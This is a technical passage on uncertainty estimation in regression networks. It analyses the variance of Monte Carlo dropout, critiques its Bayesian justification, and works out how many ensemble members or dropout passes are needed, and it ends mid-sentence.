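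Gal and Ghahramani also trained a network on Boston housing without dropout. Its RMSE was 3.07, against 2.97 with dropout, and its NLL was 2.59, against 2.46. Some of the improvement with dropout probably came from its effect on training rather than from the spread of the passes.

### What sets the size of the spread

The variance has an exact formula when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. The prediction is then a sum of contributions from K units, where unit k contributes aₖ, its value times its weight. Let zₖ be 1 if the unit survives and 0 if it drops out. The output of a pass is

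$$f=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_k}{1-p}\,a_k$$

Each zₖ has mean 1 − p and variance p(1 − p), and the units drop out independently. The mean of f is therefore the sum of the contributions, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k^2$$

With a drop probability of 0.1, p/(1 − p) is 0.111. If 100 units each contribute 0.1 to a prediction of 10, the squared contributions sum to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If 10 units each contribute 1 instead, the squared contributions sum to 10 and the standard deviation is 1.05.

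| Drop probability | 10 equal units | 100 equal units | 1,000 equal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

All nine standard deviations in the table are for a prediction of 10. The formula does not include the amount of training data or the noise in the targets, so these can affect the spread only by changing the contributions.

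The spread also grows with the size of the prediction, since doubling every contribution doubles both the prediction and its standard deviation. For example, a network without a constant term might predict a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius. If it predicted the same temperature as 293 kelvins, with the same number of equal contributions, its standard deviation would be about 15 times as large. Contributions that cancel in the prediction still add to its variance. If 50 units contribute +1 each and 50 contribute −1 each, the prediction is 0, but the standard deviation is 3.3.

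Training does put some pressure on the spread. For a target y, the expected squared error of a random pass is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\right]=\Big(y-\sum_k a_k\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k a_k^2$$

The last term is the variance from the formula above, so dropout training penalises the spread at the training inputs. This encourages the network to share each prediction among many units, because for a given total, equal contributions have the smallest sum of squares. Training does not penalise the spread at other inputs, which Postels and colleagues say is why the variance can signal unfamiliar inputs. For example, a unit that stays at zero for every flat in the training data adds nothing to the penalty, but it may respond strongly to a lighthouse.

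### Tests of the formula

In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) derived nearly the same variance for a layer of equal weights with no constant term. They then trained such a layer, with 500 units, on 3,200 targets that averaged 10. The targets had a standard deviation of 1 in one data set and 10 in the other. They estimated each trained layer's predictive variance from a million passes.

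| Drop probability | Predicted variance | Measured, noise of 1 | Measured, noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

Making the noise variance 100 times larger raised the dropout variance by less than a third. A million passes leave almost no sampling error, so the excess over the predicted values probably arose because training left the weights slightly unequal.

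Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger, non-linear network on 32,000 noisy targets that averaged 0.5 at every input, and the spread of its predictions depended on whether the last layer had a constant term. With a constant term, training drove the weights to zero, and the constant alone produced the prediction. Dropout never removes the constant, so the spread was zero. Without the constant term, the spread was uniform and grew with the drop probability.

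With 32,000 examples, the average is known almost exactly, so zero is a reasonable estimate of the network's uncertainty. But the estimate would be zero even with very little data. A linear layer trained on three different targets for a single input would also put their average into the constant, and its predictions would have no spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when targets vary widely in size, because later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the size of a prediction and its spread.

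### The Bayesian argument

The case for treating the spread as a measure of ignorance comes from variational inference, a method for approximating a posterior that is too complicated to calculate. The modeller chooses a family of simpler distributions over the weights and finds the member q of that family that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over draws from q of the logarithm of q's density divided by the posterior's. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

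$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(Y\mid X,W)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

where W stands for the weights, and X and Y for the training inputs and targets. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family of distributions in which each unit's outgoing weights are all zero with probability p and otherwise take their learned values, M. Drawing weights from q is then the same as drawing a dropout mask.

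With Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, the first term becomes a sum of squared errors, which training can estimate with one random mask per example. The second term is approximately a penalty on large weights. Dividing both by Nτ gives, apart from constants and a similar penalty on the constant terms,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(y_n-f(x_n,z_n)\right)^2+\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}\,\lVert M\rVert^2$$

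This is the ordinary loss for dropout training. The penalty's coefficient is the weight decay, λ, and solving for τ gives the formula for the noise variance. On this view, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits an approximate posterior, and the random passes are draws from it. Gal and Ghahramani show that the underlying model approximates a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers.

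By this argument, q is the closest distribution to the posterior within the chosen family, but it may still be far from the posterior. The modeller also fixes p in advance, which determines much of q's width.

### More data need not reduce the spread

Suppose we estimate the average price of one type of house from 9 sales, and the noise in each sale price has a standard deviation of $30,000. The standard error of the average is then $10,000. With 900 sales it would be $1,000, and a posterior over the average price would narrow accordingly.

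Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating every training example any number of times does not change the dropout distribution. Training minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty, and repeating the examples leaves the average unchanged. The spread would therefore be the same for the 9 sales as for 100 copies of each.

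They call the result "somewhat contrived", but it reflects the general problem that the drop probability does not depend on the data. Reducing the weight decay as the amount of data grows, as the Bayesian formula requires, does not solve this problem because a weaker penalty allows larger contributions, which increase the spread.

This matters most for programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program should explore options it has rarely tried, but with a fixed drop probability, the spread of its predictions may be the same for an option tried once and one tried a thousand times.

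### Comparison with known posteriors

An example with a single weight shows how badly the dropout distribution can match a posterior. Suppose the prediction is the weight itself and the targets average 5. With a drop probability of 0.1 and no rescaling, training sets the weight to 5. Each pass returns 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the passes have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. That standard deviation is 15 times too large if plentiful data give the true posterior a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the right size if scarce data give it a standard deviation of 3.

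Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested a model with ten weights whose posterior they could calculate exactly. Dropping each weight independently gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None of these was the true function, so the dropout distribution gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the true posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a Gaussian with independent weights and 0.8 for the best Gaussian with correlated weights.

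Any finite set of functions, including a deep ensemble, has the same infinite divergence but can still have a useful mean and variance. A more serious problem is that one set of learned weights determines the positions of all 1,024 functions, since each function is that set with some weights replaced by zero. The true posterior in this test had one peak, so the many separate peaks of the dropout distribution came from the method and not from the data.

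Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. This model attaches an on-off switch to each weight, which expresses a prior belief that many weights are zero. MC dropout leaves the switch probabilities at their prior values and finds only a single best value for each weight, whereas full Bayesian inference would use the data to learn how likely each switch is to be on.

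### Choosing or learning the drop probability

Researchers usually respond to these objections by tuning the drop probability on validation data. Results from image classification differ on how much the choice of value matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested values from 0.1 to 0.9. On two standard sets of small images, the quality of the uncertainty estimates hardly changed up to 0.7, and values of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that MC dropout was extremely sensitive to the drop probability on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even 0.1 performed badly, so the experiments used 0.05.

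The two studies may disagree partly because they used different scores. The 2022 study used average precision, which depends only on how the uncertainty ranks the predictions. In the linear-layer formula, changing p with the contributions fixed multiplies every variance by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The 2019 study used accuracy and likelihood, and likelihood also depends on the size of the uncertainty. The size of a regression error bar matters too, so the sensitivity found in 2019 is probably the better guide.

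Training can partly compensate for a change in p by changing the contributions. When Gal and Ghahramani fitted atmospheric carbon dioxide readings with drop probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the spreads differed early in training but were almost the same by the end. This result comes from one small data set and one type of network.

Other methods learn the drop probability during training. The best known is *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), which replaces the on–off switches with a smooth approximation so that training can adjust p along with the weights. Learning p addresses the objection about duplicated data, because p and the spread can both fall as data accumulate. The variational objective sums the misfit over all the examples, and this sum favours a low p because random masks add error. Another term favours randomness in the masks, but it does not grow with the data.

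Osband and colleagues accept that learning p improves the approximation but note that there is no guarantee about the remaining error. One learned value per layer also mainly adjusts the overall scale of the spread and gives little control over which inputs have a large spread.

Heiss and colleagues also list results from a stronger dropout baseline by Mukhoti and colleagues (2018). It lowered dropout's NLL to 1.72 on Energy and 1.38 on Yacht, but the 2017 deep ensembles still did better on both.

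### Gaps in the training data

A direct way to test whether the standard deviation reflects missing data is to leave a gap in the training inputs and see whether it rises there. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) does this with a wavy curve on inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper compares a dropout network, with two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop probability of 0.15, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights are sampled from the posterior.

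The experiments used 15, 50 and 150 training points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's variance stayed nearly constant across the whole range, and in some cases it was lower in the gap than near the data. Raising the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the dropout variance, but it was still not noticeably higher in the gap than elsewhere.

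The predicted curve changed a lot across four random seeds, with mean squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the variance stayed flat each time. Combining networks trained from different seeds made the variance increase where data were scarce, because the networks' predictions differed most there. The combination looked more like the Bayesian results when the networks used no dropout, as in an ordinary ensemble.

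In a two-dimensional test, the training data had a circular hole where the true function oscillated rapidly. The Gaussian process used 500 training points and the dropout network 10,000, so that both would fit the training data about equally well. The dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its variance there was the same as elsewhere. The Gaussian process's variance was higher in the hole.

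The tests used small networks and a drop probability that was fixed after an initial search. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to reject the method altogether. The comparison also favours the Gaussian process, since its variance depends directly on how far an input lies from the data.

Earlier results show the same flat shape. Heiss and colleagues trained networks on eight noiseless points from each of ten curves and repeated this 500 times per curve. Without noise, the training data give the function's exact value at each point, so the interval there should shrink to zero. The dropout intervals instead had roughly constant width. They did not narrow at the training points and widened only slightly away from them.

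A flat interval can still score reasonably well on average. Heiss and colleagues rescaled each method's intervals as favourably as possible and compared their width with their coverage on ten curves. Dropout came first or tied for first on three of them. By NLL, it came fourth of five methods on seven curves. The widths of the deep ensembles' intervals sometimes changed for no clear reason. On 200 random functions of one input, the two methods had almost the same NLL, −0.34 for dropout and −0.38 for ensembles. With two inputs, the ensembles were clearly better, at −0.77 against −0.33.

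The linear-layer formula suggests why dropout has difficulty detecting gaps in the training data. A network usually interpolates smoothly between two groups of training points, so its units contribute about as much inside the gap as at the edges, and the sum of their squared contributions hardly changes. Far outside the data, the contributions of ReLU units can grow in proportion to distance, which increases the standard deviation. Consistent with this, Postels and colleagues trained a network on a noisy sine wave with inputs from 0 to 20 and found that the dropout standard deviation increased outside that range. A wide interval far from the data is therefore not evidence that the method will detect a gap within the data.

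### Calculating the variance in one pass

Random passes are only one way to obtain the dropout variance. Postels and colleagues calculate it approximately in a single pass, by following the mean and covariance matrix of the units' values through the network:

1. At the first dropout layer, a unit with value a gets the variance p a²/(1 − p), assuming that surviving units are rescaled. The units are independent at this point, so all covariances are zero.
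2. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, which is exact.
3. A non-linear layer turns Σ into approximately JΣJᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.
4. Any later dropout layer adds its own variance to the variance already present.

Suppose two units have values of 2 and 3, and the drop probability is 0.1. Their variances are 0.44 and 1.00. If the next unit adds them with weights 1 and 0.5, its mean is 3.5 and its variance is 0.44 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.69, so its standard deviation is 0.83.

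The approximation can fail at a ReLU. Suppose a constant term shifts this unit's mean to −0.5. The derivative of the ReLU is zero there, so the calculated variance is zero. If the unit's values were Gaussian, about 27% of random passes would still give a positive output. When Postels and colleagues treat a network's units as independent, they instead use the exact variance of a Gaussian after a ReLU.

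The method is exact only when all the operations after the dropout layer are linear, as in their sine-wave example. Its main drawback is the size of the covariance matrix, which has a million entries for a layer of 1,000 units. For image networks, where each unit combines only a small neighbourhood of the image, they keep just the variances. The calculation then takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass.

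On Boston housing, the calculated variance had an NLL of 2.65, compared with 2.55 for random passes, and the run time fell from 3.47 to 0.06 seconds. On Concrete, the NLL was 3.13 compared with 3.11, with a similar reduction in run time. The calculation makes MC dropout practical for systems that must respond quickly, but it approximates the same variance, so it doesn't fix flat intervals or the dependence on the drop probability.

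### Other sources of random passes

Many other random changes can produce a set of predictions from one network. Multiplicative Gaussian noise multiplies each unit by a random number with mean 1. If the number's variance is p/(1 − p), the linear-layer formula gives the same result as for dropout. DropConnect removes individual weights instead of whole units. Gal and Ghahramani note that their Bayesian argument also covers both methods.

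*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) lists further methods. Monte Carlo batch normalisation rescales the units with statistics from randomly chosen batches of data. Masksembles uses a few fixed, partly overlapping masks instead of a new mask for each pass. Test-time augmentation changes the input instead of the network, for example by flipping a photograph. The modeller has to choose changes that should not affect the answer.

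Their own method randomly switches each unit between two activation functions, the non-linear functions that turn a unit's input into its output. During both training and prediction, a unit uses the network's original function with probability 1 − p and an alternative with probability p, normally 0.5. The method then computes the mean and variance over T passes as in MC dropout. They argue that dropout discards part of the information in every pass, while switching only transforms it differently.

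For a unit with input s that feeds a linear output with weight w, switching between functions g and h contributes the variance

$$p(1-p)\,w^2\left(g(s)-h(s)\right)^2$$

The spread therefore depends on how much the two functions differ at s, whereas dropout's spread depends on the size of the unit's output. For example, if a unit with a weight of 1 uses a ReLU or a softplus with equal probability, the functions return 0 and 0.69 at an input of 0, so the standard deviation is 0.35. At an input of 5, they return 5 and 5.007, and the standard deviation is 0.003. Dropout on the ReLU with a drop probability of 0.1 would give standard deviations of 0 and 1.67 at these inputs. The choice of the alternative function thus influences the spread most, as the drop probability does in dropout.

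Sarhangzadeh and colleagues show one regression example, on a noisy sine wave. The spread from switching was small where data were plentiful and rose where the noise was stronger and outside the training range. This pattern was clearer than with MC dropout. The main experiments cover image classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel), so they do not test whether the standard deviations are the right size for regression. The method also does not separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. A regression user would still have to estimate the noise variance and check whether the spread already includes some of it before adding the two.

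## How many members or passes are needed

An ensemble of five networks is a small sample of all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced, and 50 stochastic passes are a sample of all the masks that dropout could draw. Five other networks, or 50 other masks, would give a slightly different mean and standard deviation. More draws reduce this sampling error but not the errors that all the draws share. Beyond some number, further draws therefore require more computation but barely improve the estimates.

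### Sampling error of the mean and the spread

Let n be the number of independent draws, either members or passes, and let v be the variance over all possible draws. The average of the n predictions, μ\*, varies from sample to sample, and so does s², the spread with divisor n − 1. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give formulas for dropout passes that are equivalent to

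$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_*)=\frac{v}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(s^2)=\frac{v^2}{n}\left(\kappa-\frac{n-3}{n-1}\right)$$

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by v². It measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian, for which the second formula simplifies to 2v²/(n − 1). The relative error of a standard deviation is about half that of the variance, so for Gaussian draws it is roughly

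$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of their estimated standard deviation is about 35% of the true value with 5 draws (ensemble members or stochastic passes), 24% with 10, 10% with 50 and 2% with 1,000. For example, if the predictions of infinitely many networks had a standard deviation of 10, the estimate from five networks would fall between 3.5 and 16.7 in 95% of cases, and the estimate from 50 networks would fall between 8.0 and 12.0. Halving the error takes about four times as many draws.

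For ensembles of very wide networks, the Gaussian assumption has some support. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* uses the result that members trained with squared error have exactly Gaussian predictions in the limit of infinite width. Predictions from dropout passes can be far from Gaussian. If a single unit with a drop probability of 0.1 supplies nearly all of a prediction, κ is 8.1, and the error with ten passes is about 43%, compared with 24% for Gaussian predictions. There is also a 35% chance that the unit is kept in all ten passes, which makes the calculated standard deviation close to zero.

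Pim and Pryer also measured how fast the two sampling variances fall as the number of passes grows, using a dropout network with two outputs. On logarithmic axes the slopes were between −0.98 and −1.00, close to the −1 that the formulas predict. They built the problem so that the true mean and standard deviation were known. With 10,000 passes, the predicted means agreed with the true ones, but the predicted standard deviations did not. More passes only bring the estimate closer to the standard deviation of that network's dropout distribution, which may differ from the true one.

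### Noise makes the error less important

Sampling error in the spread affects only part of the predictive variance. If the spread makes up a fraction r of that variance, the relative error of the predictive standard deviation is about r/√(2(n − 1)).

In the running example of five members, the average noise variance is 0.254 and the spread is 0.075 (with divisor n − 1), for a total variance of 0.329. The sampling error of the spread is 0.053, which is 71% of the spread but only 16% of the total variance, so the predictive standard deviation of 0.57 has an error of about 8%. The members' noise variances also differ, ranging from 0.16 to 0.36, and their average has a standard error of 0.032. Including this raises the error in the predictive standard deviation to about 9%.

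Solving the formula for n gives the number of draws needed for a relative error ε:

$$n \approx 1+\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error to 10% requires four members when the spread makes up 23% of the variance, as in the example, 14 when it makes up half, and 51 when it makes up all of it. Five members can therefore give a reasonable error bar for an ordinary house but a very rough one for a lighthouse, where nearly all the variance comes from the spread.

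### Intervals from a few draws

Suppose there is no noise and the true value behaves like one more draw from the same Gaussian distribution as the members. This is the most favourable case, because the members share no error. Even so, the usual interval μ\* ± 1.96s from five members contains the true value only about 85% of the time, instead of the intended 95%, because the average has its own sampling error and s is sometimes much too small. Computing s with the divisor n instead of n − 1 lowers the coverage to about 82%.

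Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, corrects for both problems. The 95% interval becomes

$$\mu_* \pm t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where t₍ₙ₋₁₎ is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five members it is 2.78, and multiplying by √1.2 gives 3.04 in place of 1.96.

| Draws | Relative error of the standard deviation | Coverage of μ\* ± 1.96s | Factor that gives 95% coverage |
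|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 35% | 85% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 24% | 91% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 16% | 93% | 2.14 |
| 50 | 10% | 94% | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 95% | 1.96 |

The correction is much smaller when most of the variance comes from noise. In the running example, adding the sampling error of the average raises the predictive standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.59. If we treat the average noise variance as exact, the right factor is about 2.00, so the interval is 10.1 ± 1.17, compared with 10.1 ± 1.12 without either correction.

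The t factor protects only against having too few draws, not against an error that all the members share, as in the village example.

### The loss in squared error and CRPS

For any fixed target, the expected squared error of an average of n members is the squared error of an infinite ensemble plus v/n. Averaging n members therefore gives a fraction 1 − 1/n of the improvement that an infinite ensemble would give over a single member, which is 80% for five members and 90% for ten. In the running example, if the target behaves like one more draw plus noise, the expected squared error is 0.404 for one member, 0.344 for five, 0.337 for ten and 0.329 for an infinite ensemble.

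Without noise, as in the weather forecasters' correction, the mean of n members has 1 + 1/n times the squared error of the mean of infinitely many. For five members, that factor is 1.2.

The same factor applies to CRPS when each member predicts a single number and the forecast gives every member equal probability. At any value z, member m's predicted probability that the target is at most z is Fₘ(z), which is either 0 or 1. The ensemble's probability is the average of these, so its variance is F(z)(1 − F(z))/n, where F is the distribution of all possible members. The expected squared distance between this average and the step at the target y is therefore

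$$\mathbb{E}\left[(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y])^2\right]+\frac{F(z)(1-F(z))}{n}$$

If the target also comes from F, the first term is F(z)(1 − F(z)) as well. Adding the two terms and integrating over z gives 1 + 1/n times the CRPS of an infinite ensemble. The increase is smaller when each member outputs a whole distribution, because Fₘ(z) varies less from one member to another.

Weather forecasters have studied these effects in detail. Ferro (2008) gives expressions for the expected effect of ensemble size on the CRPS and ways to estimate it. The European weather centre ECMWF had used 50 members since December 1996 when Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, examined whether using more would bring only marginal benefits. Under the assumptions above, going from 50 members to infinitely many would improve the average CRPS by only about 2%.

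The factor matters when comparing methods that use different numbers of draws. Five draws have an expected CRPS 18% higher than 50 draws from the same distribution, so a test of five networks against 50 dropout passes favours dropout. This is simple to correct when each member predicts one number. The CRPS is then the average distance between the members and the target, minus half the average distance between two members. The usual calculation of the second average also pairs each member with itself, at a distance of zero. Leaving out those pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the score that infinitely many members would get.

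### Why the NLL suffers most

The NLL divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so underestimating the variance costs far more than overestimating it. Halving the variance doubles the error term, while raising the variance by half reduces the term by only a third. For Gaussian draws, the average inverse of the sampled variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\right]=\frac{n-1}{n-3}\cdot\frac{1}{v}$$

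This is twice the correct value for five draws, 1.29 times the correct value for ten, and infinite for three. The table compares the loss in CRPS with the loss in NLL when the target is one more draw and the spread is the whole predictive variance. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives the bias in the NLL for Gaussian forecasts made from an ensemble, and gives a corrected score whose average does not depend on ensemble size.

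| Draws | Squared error and CRPS, relative to infinitely many draws | Average increase in NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | infinite |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Adding a noise variance greatly reduces this loss because it keeps the predictive variance from falling close to zero. For the five members in the running example, the expected increase is about 0.03 instead of 0.57.

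The loss also grows with the number of outputs. Leutbecher and Baran (2024) study the NLL of multivariate normal forecasts. If a forecast uses the full covariance matrix of d outputs, estimated from n members, the expected inverse of that matrix is (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times the true inverse. With ten members, this factor is 1.29 for one output, 1.8 for three, and infinite for eight.

The inflated inverse variance largely explains why ten networks without a noise output scored so much better than five in the 2017 benchmark. The ten networks' mean predictions were no more accurate, with an RMSE on Boston housing of 3.10 against 3.09 for five. If Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divided by n when estimating the variance, the average inverse is n/(n − 3) times the correct one, or 2.5 times for five networks and 1.43 times for ten. Going from five networks to ten should then reduce the error term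 by a factor of 1.75, or by a factor of 1.56 if they divided by n − 1.

The next table tests this prediction by splitting each NLL into an error term and a logarithmic term. This report calculates the split from the paper's published RMSE and NLL. The calculation assumes Gaussian draws, the divisor n and the same true spread for every input.

| Data set | Estimated error term, five networks | Estimated error term, ten networks | Factor |
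|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 16.8 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Concrete | 14.9 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Energy | 9.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Kin8nm | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Power plant | 35.4 | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| Protein | 40.6 | 25.2 | 1.6 |

The factors for Boston housing, the power plant data and Protein fit the prediction well, and the others are not far outside its range. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the average of 1/s² is unstable with so few networks. For five Gaussian draws, 1/s² has infinite variance, so a few test points can dominate the score. On Concrete, the error bar of the NLL was 5.75 with five networks and 1.73 with ten.

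### Measured scores and running times

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw the curves in their original dropout paper. They wrote that far fewer give a reasonable estimate, and showed a plot of the carbon dioxide data with ten. A plot can look reasonable with a 24% error in the standard deviation, so theirs supports using ten passes for a quick look but not for a precise error bar.

Postels and colleagues compared their one-pass calculation with smaller numbers of random passes on Boston housing, using 10,000 passes as the reference. The average of the random passes was closer to the reference mean than the single ordinary pass only with more than about 100 passes. For the standard deviation, even 500 passes were less accurate than the calculation. For Gaussian outputs, a standard deviation estimated from 500 passes is typically off by about 3%, so the calculated value must have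 been very close to the reference.

Their calculation took about as long as 175 random passes, so it saves time only if you would otherwise run more than 175. The much larger saving in their main benchmark was relative to 10,000 passes.

The clearest measured curve for ensembles comes from image classification, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined up to ten networks trained on ImageNet. The fitted column below gives 0.770 + 0.189/M for M networks, which matches the measured NLLs for one and ten networks exactly.

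| Networks | Measured NLL | Fitted NLL | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 19.1% |
| 10 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 18.7% |

Five networks gave 88% of the NLL improvement that ten gave, close to the 89% expected if the loss is proportional to 1/M. The NLL behaves better in classification than in regression because a classifier's NLL does not contain an inverse variance.

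Comparisons between methods should use several values of n, the number of members or passes. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, criticise an earlier comparison that used eight members and eight dropout passes throughout. They calculated every score as a function of n and repeated each experiment several times. Their regression task was depth completion, which fills in missing distances in a street scene. They trained on synthetic images, tested on real ones, and found that ensembles consistently gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than MC dropout. Extra passes cannot close the gap if dropout's score levels off at a worse value than the ensemble's.

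*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) reports the running time and memory use of MC dropout and ensembles for a network that estimates distances from one photograph. Each pass or member took 3 to 4 milliseconds to run, so 18 passes or members took roughly 54 to 72 milliseconds. MC dropout needed 56 megabytes of memory for any number of passes, while 18 separate networks needed about one gigabyte. But the ensembles had better uncertainty scores than every dropout variant tested. When dropout acted only near the narrow middle layer, the passes hardly differed, and more passes would only have measured this small spread more precisely.

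Recent work still often uses very few members or passes. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues use five passes for MC dropout and five members for deep ensembles in most of their image experiments. The comparison is fair in that both methods use the same number of network evaluations, but dropout users can add passes without further training. Schäfer and colleagues needed 32 members for their shallow ensembles.

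### When more members stop helping

In one example from *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (Tzivrailis, Rosso and Kawasaki, 2026), three networks did about as well as eight. The simulation changes a physical system in small random steps and accepts or rejects each step according to how much it would change a quantity related to energy. Small neural networks, trained on only 90 configurations of the system, replace part of the exact calculation, and the simulation rejects more steps where the networks disagree.

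With a single network, the simulated system had the wrong overall properties. Three networks with the disagreement penalty corrected most of this, and using up to eight made little further difference, which Tzivrailis and colleagues attribute to the bias that the networks share. Three networks estimate a standard deviation with an error of about 50%, but some of these errors probably cancel out over the simulation's many steps.

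They also trained 800 networks and compared their predictions for two inputs. For a typical input, with a true value of 0.6, the errors were nearly Gaussian, with a mean of 0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a rare input, with a true value of 8.2, the errors were clearly biased and had heavier tails.

For the typical input, the standard error of an average of n networks is 0.3/√n, which falls below the bias of 0.027 at about 123 networks. With all 800 networks it is 0.011, so an error bar based on it would be too small even for this easy input. In general, if the variance between members is v and their shared bias is b, averaging many more than v/b² members barely improves the estimate of the mean. For an input where the bias is as large as the standard deviation between members, this limit is one network.

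The same applies to dropout. All passes through a network share the weights it learned in one training run, so adding more passes does not remove the error from that run.

### A multilevel scheme for dropout

Pim and Pryer propose reducing the number of passes with multilevel Monte Carlo. This method comes from simulations in which a coarse version takes less compute but is biased. A program runs the coarse version many times and a finer version only a few times, then corrects the bias using the average difference between them.

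In their scheme, the levels differ only in how many passes they average. With levels of 4, 8 and 16 passes, the program estimates the mean in three steps:

1. Average M₀ separate four-pass averages.
2. Add the average of M₁ differences, each between an eight-pass average and the average of its first four passes.
3. Add the average of M₂ differences, each between a 16-pass average and the average of its first eight passes.

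According to their formula, the variance of the result is

$$v\left[\frac{1}{4M_0}+\frac{1}{M_1}\left(\frac14-\frac18\right)+\frac{1}{M_2}\left(\frac18-\frac1{16}\right)\right]$$

For a budget of 1,000 passes, their rule for the best allocation gives M₀ = 103.6, M₁ = 73.2 and M₂ = 36.6. The multilevel estimate then has a variance of 0.0058v, about 5.8 times the 0.001v of a plain average of 1,000 passes. Under their formula for Gaussian passes, the multilevel estimate of the dropout variance has about 7.9 times the sampling variance of the ordinary s².

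The scheme has no bias to correct because, as Pim and Pryer note, a four-pass average already has the right expected value. The differences therefore average to zero and contribute only sampling error. Each pass in the average also takes as much compute as any other.

The formula treats the three levels as independent, although they share passes in the budget. Accounting for this lowers the factor for the mean from 5.8 to about 2.2. The factor cannot fall below 1, because equal weights give the smallest variance among unbiased weighted averages of independent draws with the same variance.

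The allocation printed in the paper is instead 83.3, 41.7 and 20.8, which uses only 667 of the 1,000 passes when the levels share passes. It is the best allocation if the levels share no passes, but its variance is then nine times that of a plain average. Pim and Pryer report efficiency gains over ordinary MC dropout, but their fixed-budget tests compare multilevel allocations only with each other, not with a plain average of 1,000 passes. Multilevel sampling could still help if the coarse level actually took less computation, for example by using a smaller network, which they mention as a possible extension.

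### Choosing a number

The right number depends on how the results will be used. Ranking inputs by their spread, as in active learning, requires less accurate estimates than reporting error bars does. Suppose one input has twice the true standard deviation of another, and the sampling errors for the two are independent. Five Gaussian draws per input rank the pair correctly 90% of the time, and ten do so 97% of the time. If one standard deviation is only 1.5 times the other, five draws are right 77% of the time, ten are right 88% of the time, and 50 are right more than 99% of the time.

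Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more passes. If 1% of all possible passes exceed some danger level, a set of 50 passes will include none of them 61% of the time. Estimating that 1% by counting, with a relative error of 10%, takes about 9,900 passes. To show how much estimated distributions vary, ECMWF drew 16 different ensembles of each size from one known distribution, with sizes from 20 to 4,000, and plotted the results. A Gaussian formula needs far fewer passes because it calculates the tail from the mean and standard deviation, but its accuracy depends on how well the Gaussian assumption holds.

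A program can also start with a few passes and add more only for inputs that are close to a decision limit. It does not need to store the earlier outputs. If two batches of n₁ and n₂ passes have means a₁ and a₂ and variances s₁² and s₂², the variance of all n passes together is

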